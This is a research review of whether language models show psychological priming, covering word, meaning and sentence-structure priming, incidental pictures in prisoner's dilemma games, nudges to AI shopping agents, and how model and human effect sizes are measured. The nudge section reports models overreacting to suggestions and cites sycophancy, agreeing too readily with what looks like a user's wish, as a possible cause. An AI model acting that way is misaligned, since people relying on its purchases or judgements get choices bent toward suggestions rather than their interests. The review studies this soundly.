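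A bigger weakness is that the account can fit almost any result after the fact, because anyone free to choose the kinds of text and their prior probabilities can describe every cue as evidence of something. A stricter test would be to estimate in advance how much more often a cue occurs in one kind of training text than another, and then use that estimate to predict the size of the cue's effect. For now, the account plausibly explains why irrelevant words have influence, but it does not predict well how much influence a particular word will have.

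### Related words and recent meanings

Researchers began borrowing priming experiments from psychology well before chatbots became popular. A model's response time depends on the length of the prompt, not on how hard a word is, so they measured probabilities instead. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) defines semantic priming as a higher probability for a target word after a related word than after an unrelated one. For example, BERT shows priming if it gives "pilot" a higher probability of completing "I want to become a ..." after "airplane" than after "table". In their review of earlier work, Pucci and colleagues report that related words systematically affected BERT's predictions.

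Shaki's team found that the priming effect in GPT-3 depended on how they presented the prime. They measured the model's confidence that each of 300 target words, written with spaces between its letters, could form a word. When the prompt stated that the prime "is a word", average confidence for four-letter targets was 56 percent after an unrelated prime and 76 percent after a related one. When the prime appeared as the answer to an earlier request for an arbitrary word, the figures were 78 and 85 percent. When the prime stood alone at the top of the prompt, the benefit disappeared. Confidence for four-letter targets was then 79 percent after an unrelated prime and 74 percent after a related one, and longer targets showed no reliable difference.

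This result counts against the idea that any word pushes the model toward related words, because the bare word, the most incidental of the three cues, didn't help. Shaki and colleagues suggest that attention may concentrate on a prime that looks relevant to the question and give little weight to one that seems out of place. That would also fit with the model inferring what the text is about, because a statement that one string is a word makes it more likely that the conversation is about real words.

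A later test on GPT-4o mini found a weak effect even with bare primes. In *Semantic Priming in GPT* (2025), Colombi and Strapparava put a related or unrelated word before a sentence with a gap. For example, "below" (related) or "postage" (unrelated) came before "The Ferrari finished six places ... the Mercedes", where the target was "above". In the 127 pairs for which they had both probabilities, the target was significantly more probable after related primes. But they lacked about 40 percent of the probabilities, mostly because they could see only the model's leading candidates for each token. When they estimated the missing values, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.088).

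Neither analysis is conclusive. The complete pairs don't represent the whole set, because their targets were already fairly likely. The estimates assume that values were missing more or less at random, which is doubtful when unlikely targets are the ones that go missing. Full access to the model's probabilities would avoid the problem.

Cai and colleagues found a clearer effect with word meanings. They gave ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open chatbot, a set of sentences and then asked for associations to ambiguous words. When an earlier sentence had used "post" to mean a job, for example, an association such as "work" counted as matching that meaning. ChatGPT gave matching associations 53 percent of the time after such a sentence and 33 percent of the time without one. For Vicuna the figures were 32 and 15 percent. To test whether the topic alone was responsible, a third condition replaced "post"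 with "job" in the earlier sentence. The rates were then only 38 percent for ChatGPT and 19 percent for Vicuna, neither significantly above the rate without a prime. The effect required the ambiguous word itself to have appeared earlier, which suggests a link between a word and its recent meaning.

In another of their experiments, ChatGPT's rate of American associations to words such as "bonnet" rose from 36 to 46 percent when users introduced themselves as American instead of British, and Vicuna's rose from 33 to 62 percent. The change in output looks just like priming, but it shows an inference about the speaker, because the introduction is a good reason to expect the American meaning and not an incidental cue.

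### Sentence structure

Structural priming has produced the clearest disagreement about whether models show a human kind of priming. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) used a measure that later studies adopted. It compares the probability of a target sentence after two primes:

priming effect = log P(target | same structure) − log P(target | other structure)

A positive value means, for instance, that "The baker gave the lady the cake" is more likely after "The girl gave the boy the ball" than after "The girl gave the ball to the boy". The early models showed priming by this measure, and the effect was stronger when the prime and target shared words.

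Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) questioned this conclusion in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*. They took sentences from the earlier work and added a condition with no prime. To check that the results didn't depend on one network's peculiarities, they made 50 variants of each of nine models by switching off random units. In BERT, its smaller relative DistilBERT and the original GPT, a prime with the same structure as the target didn't raise the target's probability above its level with no prime. In the GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, such a prime did raise the probability, but a prime with the other structure had, on average, 96 percent as large an effect.

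Most of the benefit in those models therefore came from having a related sentence in the context, whatever its structure. Roberts and colleagues concluded that models generally don't show structural priming. Their control is valuable because comparing primed sentences only with unprimed ones would have exaggerated the structural effect about 25 times. But the 96 percent figure doesn't mean the structural effect is zero. The standard measure already subtracts the influence of the other-structure prime, so it detects the remaining 4 percent, and an effect that small can still be consistent. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 355 million parameters.

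Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, tested larger models, most with about 7 billion parameters, including both base and chat versions. When the prime and target shared no words, only 26 to 38 percent of the items showed priming for both structures. In many of the others, one structure became more likely after a matching prime and the other became less likely. Part of this imbalance comes from the measure, because the two versions of a target begin with the same words, and anything that makes those words more likely after one prime counts in favor of one structure and against the other. When Jumelet and colleagues scored only the words after the two versions diverge, the imbalance shrank but didn't disappear.

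Sharing words between the prime and target made priming stronger and more balanced, even when the words were ones such as "the" and "to". Human structural priming doesn't depend on repeating such words. Pucci and colleagues cite other work in which models predicted human priming less well when sentences shared these words, which suggests that models respond more to word repetition than people do. But Jumelet's team found that a less expected prime had a stronger effect on models, as it does in people.

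Those studies measured how probable a given sentence was. Pucci's team tested whether structural priming also affects what models write. They gave seven base models the start of a sentence, either with no prime or after a prime that had one of two grammatical structures or neither. All seven models produced each structure most often after a prime with the same structure, even when the sentences shared no words. The comparison with the opposite structure addresses the main objection from Roberts and colleagues, because a general benefit of context can't explain why the matching prime had a larger effect. Another model classified the completed sentences and matched human labels 86 to 90 percent of the time in the samples the team checked, so the reported rates are approximate.

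Chatbots show the effect too. After completing a sentence with the "gave the book to the man" pattern, ChatGPT used the same pattern in 71 percent of its next completions, compared with 58 percent after the "gave the man the book" pattern. Cai and colleagues found a larger difference in Vicuna, 81 against 51 percent. Priming by more abstract patterns is less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, adjusted its reading of pronouns to recent grammatical patterns but not to recent patterns of meaning. FLAN-UL2's results showed no meaningful pattern.

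### Repeated words in base models, instruct models and people

The most detailed comparison with people concerns repetition. In August 2026, Ren and Wang published tests of seven base and eight instruct models from five families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters each. They ran two experiments on the models and repeated both with people.

In the first, models classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. Priming was the change in log P(correct) − log P(incorrect) since the noun's first appearance.

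By the fourth showing, the margin had risen by between 5.04 and 6.89 in every base model. A rise of 5 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 150. The number of intervening words made no detectable difference.

Instruct models varied much more. By the fourth showing, the margin had risen by between 2.05 and 3.80 in six of them, but had fallen by 1.63 in Mistral and by 4.14 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Where the margin fell, repetition made the model less sure of the right answer, though it did not necessarily make the model answer wrongly. The benefit of repetition usually weakened with distance, and this decline remained statistically significant in five of the eight models after correction for multiple tests. In the instruct version of LLaMA 3, each additional intervening word reduced the margin by about 0.30.

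The second experiment used sentences with many plausible endings, such as "Greg looked down and realized he was missing his ...". The target was "ring", which only 15 percent of people had given in an earlier survey. Each of 21 target words completed four different sentences. By the fourth, the target's log-probability had risen by 2.11 to 4.12 in base models, making it about 8 to 62 times as likely, and by 0.61 to 1.85 in instruct models, making it about 2 to 6 times as likely. No model showed interference on average, but the benefit again declined with distance only in the instruct models.

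The 40 people who sorted nouns became faster and more accurate, with correct answers rising from 92.3 to 97.1 percent. Another 38 people completed sentences, producing the target 11.2 percent of the time without seeing it beforehand, 28.4 percent after reading it once in another sentence, and 41.7 percent after three exposures. Both effects of repetition weakened with distance, but even at the longest distance tested, people produced the target more often than when they hadn't seen it.

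| | Base models | Instruct models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition | Strong benefit in all seven | Usually a smaller benefit, with interference in two of eight when sorting nouns | Benefit in both tasks |
| More items between repetitions | No detectable change | Usually a weaker benefit | Weaker benefit |
| Rare words compared with common ones | No difference | No difference | Larger gain in speed for rare words |

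People therefore fall between the two kinds of model. Repetition always helped them, as it helped base models, but distance mattered, as it did in instruct models. Response times and log-probabilities have different units, so Ren and Wang compare only these patterns, not the sizes of the effects. The human sorting experiment also used only 10 of the 182 nouns.

### Copying an answer or recognizing a word

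The large benefits of repetition in the sorting task come mostly from having the earlier answers in the context, rather than from easier processing of a repeated word. When "tiger" returned, the prompt already contained "tiger" followed by "living", so a model could do well by finding the earlier entry and copying its label. Ren and Wang tested this by replacing the earlier answers with dots. The average benefit in base models fell to 0.70, about 15 percent of its previous size. In each of the eight instruct models, repetition now reduced the average margin.

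The remaining 15 percent is the best estimate of what repeating the word contributes without an answer to copy. Another test suggests that this contribution isn't zero. The models first learned to label living things A and nonliving things B, and then had to reverse the labels. Pure copying should have made familiar words harder to label. Instead, the base version of LLaMA 3 had a margin 1.00 higher for familiar words than for new ones. Three of the seven base models showed a significant benefit for familiar words, and no instruct model did.

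Ren and Wang also tested whether attention causes the effect. They ranked attention heads by how well their attention to a word's earlier appearances predicted the size of priming, and disabled the top ten. In the base version of LLaMA 3, the gain fell from 6.89 to 2.62, while disabling ten random heads left it at 6.12. In the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 2.5, it fell from 5.52 to 1.84, while disabling random heads left it at 5.21. Ten heads that retrieve earlier occurrences therefore account for more than half of the effect in each of these two models.

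Disabling the top heads barely affected the matching instruct models, where the gain fell from 2.05 to 1.97 and from 2.31 to 2.14. Ren and Wang conclude that instruct models still retrieve the earlier word, but that later processing limits its effect on the answer. The evidence for this is weaker because attention to earlier occurrences predicted priming poorly in instruct models, so the ranking may have missed the heads that matter.

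### What post-training changes

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an instruct model, changes how models respond to repetition. Ren and Wang describe the change as a shift from automatic processing, which is fast and hard to disrupt, to controlled processing, which depends more on context. This is a useful description of the pattern, but the results don't seem to show that instruct models are better at judging which earlier words are relevant. An earlier correct answer, such as that a tiger is a living thing, remains good evidence however many words follow it. The base models used that evidence at every distance, while two instruct models became less sure of the correct answer after seeing it before.

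A simpler explanation is that post-training discourages repetition, because people dislike chatbots that repeat themselves. Ren and Wang consider this possible but don't settle on a cause. They compared finished models, so they couldn't separate the effect of example conversations from that of training on people's preferences. Testing saved copies of one model at successive stages of post-training would help separate the two.

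Model size also matters, at least in one family. In the sorting task, the change in margin fell from +3.78 to +3.31, +2.31 and −4.14 as Qwen 2.5 instruct models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, while it stayed between +5.18 and +5.59 for the base models. This is too little evidence to predict how current frontier systems behave, which are newer and have had much more post-training, but it shows that results from base models can't simply be applied to the chatbots people use.

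### Which kinds of priming carry over

Repetition priming has the clearest counterpart in base models, although the largest reported effects mostly come from retrieving earlier answers. The counterpart is only partial in instruct models, because repetition can help, have a fading effect or interfere. Structural priming also has a real counterpart in the sentences that both base models and chatbots write, and the effect remains when the comparison is a prime of the opposite structure. Models seem to depend on repeated words more than people do, so the similar behavior doesn't necessarily come from a similar process.

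The evidence for word-meaning priming is good, but it comes from two chatbots from early 2023. Semantic priming is the most dependable of these effects in people, but in GPT models it can depend on how the prompt introduces the prime and how researchers handle missing probabilities. The differences between people and models come partly from the published tests, since psychologists can average over thousands of people, while many model experiments rely on a few hundred prompts.

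None of these experiments tested behavioral priming, because the cue and the response were both linguistic and usually shared a word, a meaning or a grammatical pattern. The mechanism allows an incidental cue to influence a decision about money or cooperation, but these experiments do not show whether it does, or by how much.

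## Whether incidental cues change what models decide

Researchers test whether a cue changes a model's decision by giving the model options with known payoffs and checking whether it chooses differently when the cue is present. Ong's game closely resembles the human experiments on behavioral priming because the picture in the prompt is unrelated to the payoffs.

### Kind and selfish pictures

Ong used three image generators to make 30 pictures of kind, helpful people and 30 of selfish, aggressive people. Each model played 200 rounds with each picture. The summary of earlier rounds was always empty, so each choice was a first move and the models had no information about how their opponent played.

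The table shows average defections per 200 rounds. The last two columns show how many more defections the selfish pictures produced when Ong changed the prompt.

| Model | Kind picture | Selfish picture | Difference | Difference with "Ignoring the image" | Difference with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.2 | 13.9 | 10.7 | 6.3 | Not tested |
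| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 183.4 | 193.5 | 10.1 | 2.3 | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 59.6 | 76.8 | 17.2 | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 126.3 | 146.5 | 20.2 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 158.8 | 158.9 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −6.6 |

By the usual formula, the effect sizes for GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and Pixtral are between 0.87 and 1.37, which is large by convention. But the models' choices changed by only 10 percentage points at most, in Pixtral, and Ong notes that an effect of this size may not matter in some applications.

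The order of the five affected models roughly reverses when the effect is measured in log-odds. GPT-4o has the smallest change in defections but the largest shift in log-odds, about 1.6, which makes defection roughly five times as likely. Qwen's shift is only about 0.4. GPT-4o defects so rarely that a few unusual pictures could account for much of its effect, so the exact size is uncertain. Even so, a model that almost always cooperates is not necessarily less sensitive than one that often defects.

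### What any picture does

The weak point of the experiment is that some models changed their play when shown any picture. Pixtral defected 74 times in 200 rounds with no picture, and 126 times on average with a picture of someone being kind. That increase of 52 is more than two and a half times the effect of replacing a kind picture with a selfish one. If kindness had simply primed cooperation, defections should have fallen.

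Other models changed in different ways. Claude never defected without a picture but defected about three times in 200 rounds with a kind one. Qwen defected 80 times without a picture, about 20 fewer times with kind pictures, and about as often with selfish ones. LLaMA defected 172 times without a picture and 159 times with either type. It may have responded to the presence of a picture but not to its content, although Ong calls it robust. The figures without pictures come from a single run of 200 rounds and could be off by 10 or more by chance, which could explain much of LLaMA's change but not Pixtral's.

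Ong suggests that the pictures may have distracted the models and leaves the question for later work. A condition with a neutral picture, such as a chair, would help answer it. The comparison between kind and selfish pictures is still valid because both conditions include a picture, but it can't show whether the kind pictures encouraged cooperation or the selfish ones encouraged defection.

The kind pictures also differed a lot in their effects. The standard deviation between pictures was 25 defections, whereas chance would have produced about 7 if every picture had affected Pixtral equally. Something other than the general idea of kindness must have influenced Pixtral, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

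### People in the same game

In a similar study with people, Kay and Ross reported in 2003 that words about cooperation or competition changed how participants intended to play a prisoner's dilemma. The study had only 56 participants, divided among four groups. *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a close replication with 346 students in Argentina. The replication team chose this finding partly because it was intuitive, and they suspected that people accept unsurprising results without much evidence.

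The students unscrambled 24 sentences, 16 of which contained either cooperative or competitive words, and then rated on a five-point scale which option they would choose. The average was 2.65 after cooperative words and 2.78 after competitive ones, not a significant difference. The words also didn't significantly change the share of other people the students expected to cooperate (51 and 53 percent). A second experiment, in which 110 people were paid according to their decisions, also found no effect.

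Kay and Ross no longer had their original materials, so the replication team surveyed local students to choose suitable words. In the replication, 139 participants answered at least one question about the game's rules incorrectly, but the result was the same without them.

The two experiments differ too much to show that the cue affects models and not people. The students read words, while the models saw pictures. The replication also had enough people to detect the effect that Kay and Ross reported, but not necessarily one as small as Qwen's. Detecting a rise in defection from 30 to 38 percent with 80 percent power would take about 550 people per group, and the replication had about 170. Giving models the same scrambled sentences would allow a better comparison.

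### Defaults, suggestions and highlights

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) compared models and people directly. They gave 14 models a text version of a game that other researchers had already tested on people. The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize worth a certain number of points. Each cell contains the number of prizes of that type in that basket, which is hidden at first. The player can reveal cells, usually losing 2 points for each, and then chooses a basket.

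If prize A is worth 10 points and prize B is worth 20, a basket with six As and five Bs earns 160 points, or 152 if the player revealed four cells first. Choosing at random earns about 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

The researchers then changed how they presented the baskets:

| Change | What they measured | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A default basket that the player can accept or decline | Choosing that basket | 88% | 99–100% in six models |
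| A random basket suggested at the start | Choosing that basket | 35% | Significantly higher in at least eight models |
| An extra basket suggested after a first choice | Switching to that basket | 25% | 42–77% in many models, but 13% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% in o3 Mini |
| A lower price for revealing one row, when that row is not the most valuable | Revealing a cell from that row first | 57% | 83–100% in eight models |

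Without a default, people chose the same basket 51 percent of the time, so the default affected them strongly too. With the default, people ended up with that basket in 88 percent of trials and GPT-5 Mini in 99 percent, so people ended up with a different basket about 12 times as often.

Small differences between people and language models deserve less weight, because the estimates for people shifted when the researchers changed their statistical model. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version with eight language models, estimated that people accepted late suggestions 34 percent of the time. The 2026 version put the figure at 25 percent, using the same human experiment.

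### Advice is not a prime

None of these changes is an incidental cue, because each gives the player a possible reason to choose differently. For example, one suggestion in the 2025 version reads, "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" This gives the player free information along with the advice. A player who has revealed nothing else has a good reason to prefer basket 6 to one with unknown contents.

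The default is also useful, because it is the basket with the most prizes in total. People earned an average of 161 points without a default and 175 with one. With a default, nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179, so models that always took it did at least as well as people who sometimes refused it. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a model that accepts every default will also accept a bad one.

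The highlight is a price cut from 3 points per cell to 1. Even calling it a nudge is doubtful, because the usual definition excludes changes that noticeably affect economic incentives. The highlight can still be useful when it marks a row other than the most valuable one. In one example from the earlier version, the three prizes are worth 1, 13 and 16 points. If the discount applied to the 13-point prize, starting there would provide almost as much useful information as starting with the 16-point prize, for a third of the points. The human rate of 57 percent is therefore not a standard of good play.

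Suggestions provide better evidence that models overreact. GPT-4o earned 171 points without suggestions, the same as people. But in the earlier version, none of the eight models averaged more than 159 points after an early suggestion, while people still earned 172. Some models may have relied on suggestions because they had gathered little other information. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, rarely revealed any cells. That can't explain GPT-4o Mini, which often uncovered whole rows or columns and still accepted early suggestions more often than people did.

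In the earlier version, Cherep and colleagues suggest that the cause might be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users that models can acquire from training on human feedback. If so, the models are giving too much weight to what looks like a user's wish. This would be a problem for an AI agent that makes purchases, but a different one from being influenced by an irrelevant word.

The effect also appears outside the basket game. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on shopping websites and found that nudges shifted their choices even between otherwise identical products. People were much less sensitive. The models also responded to ratings and prices, which are good reasons to choose a product, and to the order of the products, which usually isn't.

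Ong's shaded tables of losses are closer to a pure test of incidental cues, because the colors add no information about the game. Gemini defected in 380 of 1,000 rounds when green marked mutual cooperation and in 964 when it marked mutual defection, a change of 58 percentage points, compared with 5 for the kind and selfish pictures. The colors had smaller but significant effects on GPT-4o, Pixtral and Qwen, and no significant effect on Claude, which had responded to the pictures. Ong used only one pair of tables, and green could still imply a recommendation.

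### Primes borrowed from psychology

The cues in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) came directly from human experiments. The study used GPT-4o mini to simulate a public goods game in which four players each receive $20 and decide how much to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by 60 percent and the players split it equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 40 cents to the person who gave it, but everyone is better off if everyone contributes.

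In a 2014 experiment with 100 people, participants contributed about 60 percent of their money when the researchers called the game the "Teamwork Game" and 40 percent when they called it the "Taxation Game". Model-simulated players showed the same pattern with a somewhat larger gap. However, a game's name is a weak example of an incidental cue because it suggests how the other players will behave.

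A second test used phrases less directly connected to the game. Some players had supposedly read phrases such as "we are family" and "caring for each other", and others phrases such as "I want to profit". The first group contributed about 65 percent of their money and the second about 30 percent. This difference is much larger than the effect of Ong's pictures.

The cue was probably less incidental than the setup suggests. Sreedhar's team put the sentences in each player's private biography, which defines the character the model plays. Writers usually have a reason for mentioning that a character has just read "we are family", so a model that continues the story sensibly will make Alice generous. The team also gave the cooperative sentences only to Alice and Bob and the selfish ones only to Casey and David. Players took turns in alphabetical order, so the cue's effect can't be fully separated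 from the effect of the player's name or position.

Sreedhar and colleagues argue that the model wasn't just repeating a known result, because they knew of no experiment that had used these sentences in a public goods game. But almost anyone could guess which sentences are supposed to make people generous, and a model that has learned what such experiments are expected to show could produce that effect even if people don't. The failed prisoner's dilemma replication shows that an intuitive result can be wrong, so a simulation that matches intuition is weak evidence about people.

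The effect also faded. In a five-round version that used the two names, the "Teamwork" players' contributions fell from 75 to 55 percent and the "Taxation" players' rose from 30 to 45 percent, so the gap shrank from 45 percentage points to 10. By then the players had heard the results of earlier rounds, which were better evidence of what to expect than a name. This fits the account that a cue matters most when the context contains little else, though the experiment can't separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of time.

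### Instructions and reasoning

If models treat Ong's pictures as hints about how to play, telling them to ignore the picture should remove the effect. The instruction reduced the difference in choices between kind and selfish pictures in all five affected models, but the reduction was significant only in GPT-4o. Qwen and Pixtral kept more than 80 percent of the difference. This is the study's best evidence for in-context priming in the strict sense, because the picture still influenced the choice after the prompt had removed any reason to use it. But both models are fairly small and may simply be worse at following the instruction.

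Step-by-step reasoning worked better. Ong asked the three models with publicly available weights to consider the other player's thinking and plan ahead before answering. In Qwen and Pixtral, the difference between kind and selfish pictures was no longer significant, and both models defected more often overall. In this game, defecting loses less money in a single round whatever the other player does, so working through the payoffs gives the model a reason to defect that is unrelated to the picture.

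The result for LLaMA is less clear. With reasoning, it defected slightly less after selfish pictures than after kind ones, but the difference wasn't significant and could easily be chance. Ong nevertheless concludes that reasoning may amplify the influence of a picture that had little effect at first.

Asking models to reason step by step did little to reduce their sensitivity in the basket game. This may be because a default or suggestion looks relevant and can become part of the reasoning, whereas careful reasoning makes it easier to leave out an irrelevant picture. Another possible explanation is that most of the models were not good enough at the game for extra reasoning to help.

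Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did better. At their normal settings, GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet didn't differ significantly from people in their responses to defaults, suggestions or misleading highlights. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on defaults and suggestions but followed misleading highlights 86 percent of the time. People are strongly affected by defaults themselves, so a model that matches them isn't immune.

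The amount of reasoning matters even within one model. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the default basket 99 percent of the time and accepted 64 percent of early suggestions. With medium reasoning, it chose the default less often than people did. But more reasoning didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading highlights more often at the higher of its two reasoning settings.

Reasoning is also expensive. For GPT-5 in the default trials, a low level of reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal level, and a medium level cost more than 100 times as much. A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day has a strong incentive to choose the cheaper setting, where the agent is easier to influence.

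### How reliable are the effects?

Within a single model, the effects are easy to repeat. Ong's comparison uses 12,000 rounds per model, and chance is very unlikely to explain the differences in Qwen or Claude. It is less certain that new pictures would have the same effect. One of the image generators often produced near-copies, with the same characters and only an object changed, so the 30 pictures in each group are not 30 independent tests.

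There is less evidence across different wordings. Ong described the picture experiment's rules in only one way, and Sreedhar's team used one set of sentences for each condition. A study of emotionally sensitive conversations suggests that wording can matter a great deal. Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, presented 653 personal concerns to seven small models under five framings. When the prompt resembled a formal record, Gemma-9B inferred more about the person's situation than the text supported in 63 percent of its replies. A framing based on institutional responsibility had no significant overall effect, and Qwen-1.5B changed relatively little under any framing. These framings aren't purely incidental, since someone who wants a formal record may want a different kind of answer.

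Models also differ in which cues affect them. The selfish pictures increased defection in five of Ong's six models and reduced it in none. But Claude responded to pictures and not colors, while Gemini responded far more to colors. A model's response to one cue is therefore a poor guide to its response to another.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of tests on newer models. The most recent models in the basket game are from 2025, and developers have since released more capable ones. The results from GPT-5 and o3 suggest that these newer models could be less sensitive to nudges when they reason at length. The experiments don't show whether the same is true of irrelevant pictures, because none of them tested a reasoning model with one.

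These results also come from the teams that designed the experiments. In research on human priming, the strongest predictor of a successful replication was whether an original author was involved. Independent tests should be much easier with models, since anyone can download Qwen or Pixtral and run the same prompts with new pictures.

The evidence indicates that some cues reliably change the choices of particular models under particular prompts. Defaults and suggestions affect many models, although reasoning can reduce the effect to human levels. The evidence for cues that are irrelevant to the choice comes mainly from one study of six older models, in which replacing a kind picture with a selfish one changed the defection rate by at most about 10 percentage points.

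## Whether the human and model results are measured alike

Pictures depicting selfishness changed the choices of five of the six models Ong tested, while independent teams have found no average effect of incidental cues on people's behavior. Part of this contrast could come from how researchers measure models and people. A model's answers usually vary less than a group of people's, and researchers can easily collect thousands of answers from a model. The model's training data may also include a description of the experiment.

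### The same shift with less noise

Suppose a cue raises the average answer on a rating scale by 0.2 points in both people and a model. People differ from one another, so their answers have a standard deviation of 1.0. The model's answers vary only through random sampling and have a standard deviation of 0.3.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average answer | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
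| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Cohen's d | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| t with 50 answers per group | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Significant at the 5 percent level | No | Yes |

For two groups of size n, t equals d × √(n/2), and with 50 per group, t must exceed about 1.98 to be significant. The cue shifted both averages by the same amount, but a researcher who looked only at significance would conclude that the cue primes the model and not people.

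Averaging over many choices also removes most of the chance variation in single ones. Ong counted defections per 200 rounds for each picture, whereas many human studies measure each person once. The standard deviation of a single choice is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of defecting. Qwen's defection rate rose from 29.8 percent with kind pictures to 38.4 percent with selfish ones. Dividing that difference by the single-choice standard deviation of 0.47 gives a d of 0.18, compared with about 1.4 for the 200-round totals. The same conversion gives a d between 0.13 and 0.27 for the five affected models. These effects are small by the usual standards of psychology, and they are fairer to compare with experiments in which each person chooses once.

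Low temperatures can inflate d much further. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, ran 14 psychology experiments on four models at several temperatures. At the two lowest settings, 12 effects exceeded 4.0 in size and the largest reached 21.6. Even a weak influence can produce such a value. A shift of 0.2 points gives a d of 20 if the standard deviation is 0.01. If all the answers are identical, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

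The remedy is to report the shift in its original units, such as scale points or percentage points, for both people and models. If a comparison needs Cohen's d, dividing both shifts by the human standard deviation keeps them on one scale. The human study also needs enough participants to detect a shift as small as the one found in the model.

### A thousand samples are not a thousand participants

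Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, sampled GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times for each experiment. In a survey about moral values, the model chose a conservative political identity in 99.6 percent of runs. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, it chose a liberal identity in 99.3 percent. Each figure precisely measures the response to one prompt, but neither is strong evidence of the model's politics.

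A thousand people bring a thousand different histories to a question. A thousand samples from one prompt bring only repeated draws from the same probabilities. More samples therefore reduce the uncertainty about that prompt, but not the uncertainty about whether another wording would give the same result. If a study uses W wordings with n samples per group for each, the standard error of the cue's average effect is

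SE = √(τ²/W + 2σ²/(W × n))

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect between wordings and σ is the standard deviation of answers to the same prompt. Suppose both are 0.3 and the average effect is 0.2:

| Design | Samples per group | Standard error if the analysis ignores wording | Full standard error | Effect divided by full standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 samples per group | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
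| 20 wordings, 50 samples per group for each | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.07 | 2.9 |

Only the design with 20 wordings provides good evidence that the effect holds for wordings in general. An analysis that ignores wording hides this difference, because it puts the effect at about 15 times its standard error in both designs.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) describes a study by Pagliaro of eleven cognitive biases in eight models. For most of the biases, the choice of wording created more uncertainty than random sampling did. Many effects were significant when Pagliaro analyzed individual trials but failed a stricter test that compared wordings.

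Researchers also need to test many stimuli and many models. A picture of selfishness might differ from a picture of kindness in its colors or number of people, and using many pictures helps separate the effect of selfishness from the effects of those details. A result from one model may not hold for another. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), average susceptibility to cognitive biases ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 percent across models. Adding detail to the prompts improved resistance to one bias by up to 14.9 percent and weakened resistance to another by up to 8.8 percent.

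A fair design would sample wordings, stimuli and models, and estimate the uncertainty from all three. One method is the bootstrap, in which the researcher repeatedly draws from the collected data at random, with replacement, and recalculates the effect each time. For the model data, the researcher should draw whole wordings and stimuli first, then individual answers within those. For the human data, the researcher should draw participants and stimuli. A claim about language models in general also requires resampling the models, preferably by developer, because models from one company may share training data. With only six models, the uncertainty will remain large however many rounds each one plays.

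Researchers should also choose the wordings and settings in advance. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that because data take little effort to collect, researchers can easily search through prompts, parameters and scoring rules until something looks significant. Someone who tries 20 wordings of a cue that does nothing should expect about one significant result at the 5 percent level.

### What 156 experiments found

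In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), Cui, Li and Zhou compared models with people on a much larger scale. They chose 156 experiments from 50 articles published in five psychology and management journals between 2015 and 2024. The original participants had read a scenario and answered questions about it. Cui, Li and Zhou gave the scenarios to GPT-4, released in 2023, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, both released in 2024, and collected as many answers from each model as each original study had participants.

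| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant human main effects reproduced | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| Significant model results where the human main effect was not significant | 68% | 80% | 83% |
| Average effect size relative to people's | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| Increase in the difference between group means | 147% | 271% | 234% |
| Decrease in the standard deviation | 45% | 52% | 44% |

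A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the others. The models did less well on interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, and reproduced 46 to 63 percent of them.

The last two rows show that low noise explains only part of the difference. A 45 percent smaller standard deviation would by itself make d about 1.8 times as large, but the models' group averages also moved further apart than people's did in the original units. The imaginary model with a standard deviation of 0.3 is less noisy than these models were on average. With GPT-4's average reduction, a shift of 0.2 points would give a d of 0.36 and a t of 1.8, just short of significance.

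The model results most relevant to priming are those for cases where the human studies found no significant effect. Cui and colleagues offer two explanations for significant model results in these cases. The models' cleaner data may reveal real effects that were too small for the human studies to detect, or the models may show effects that people don't have. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, partly because a nonsignificant human result doesn't show that the effect is zero. The counts of significant results also include effects in either direction, so some of the models' effects may be in the opposite direction from the human trend.

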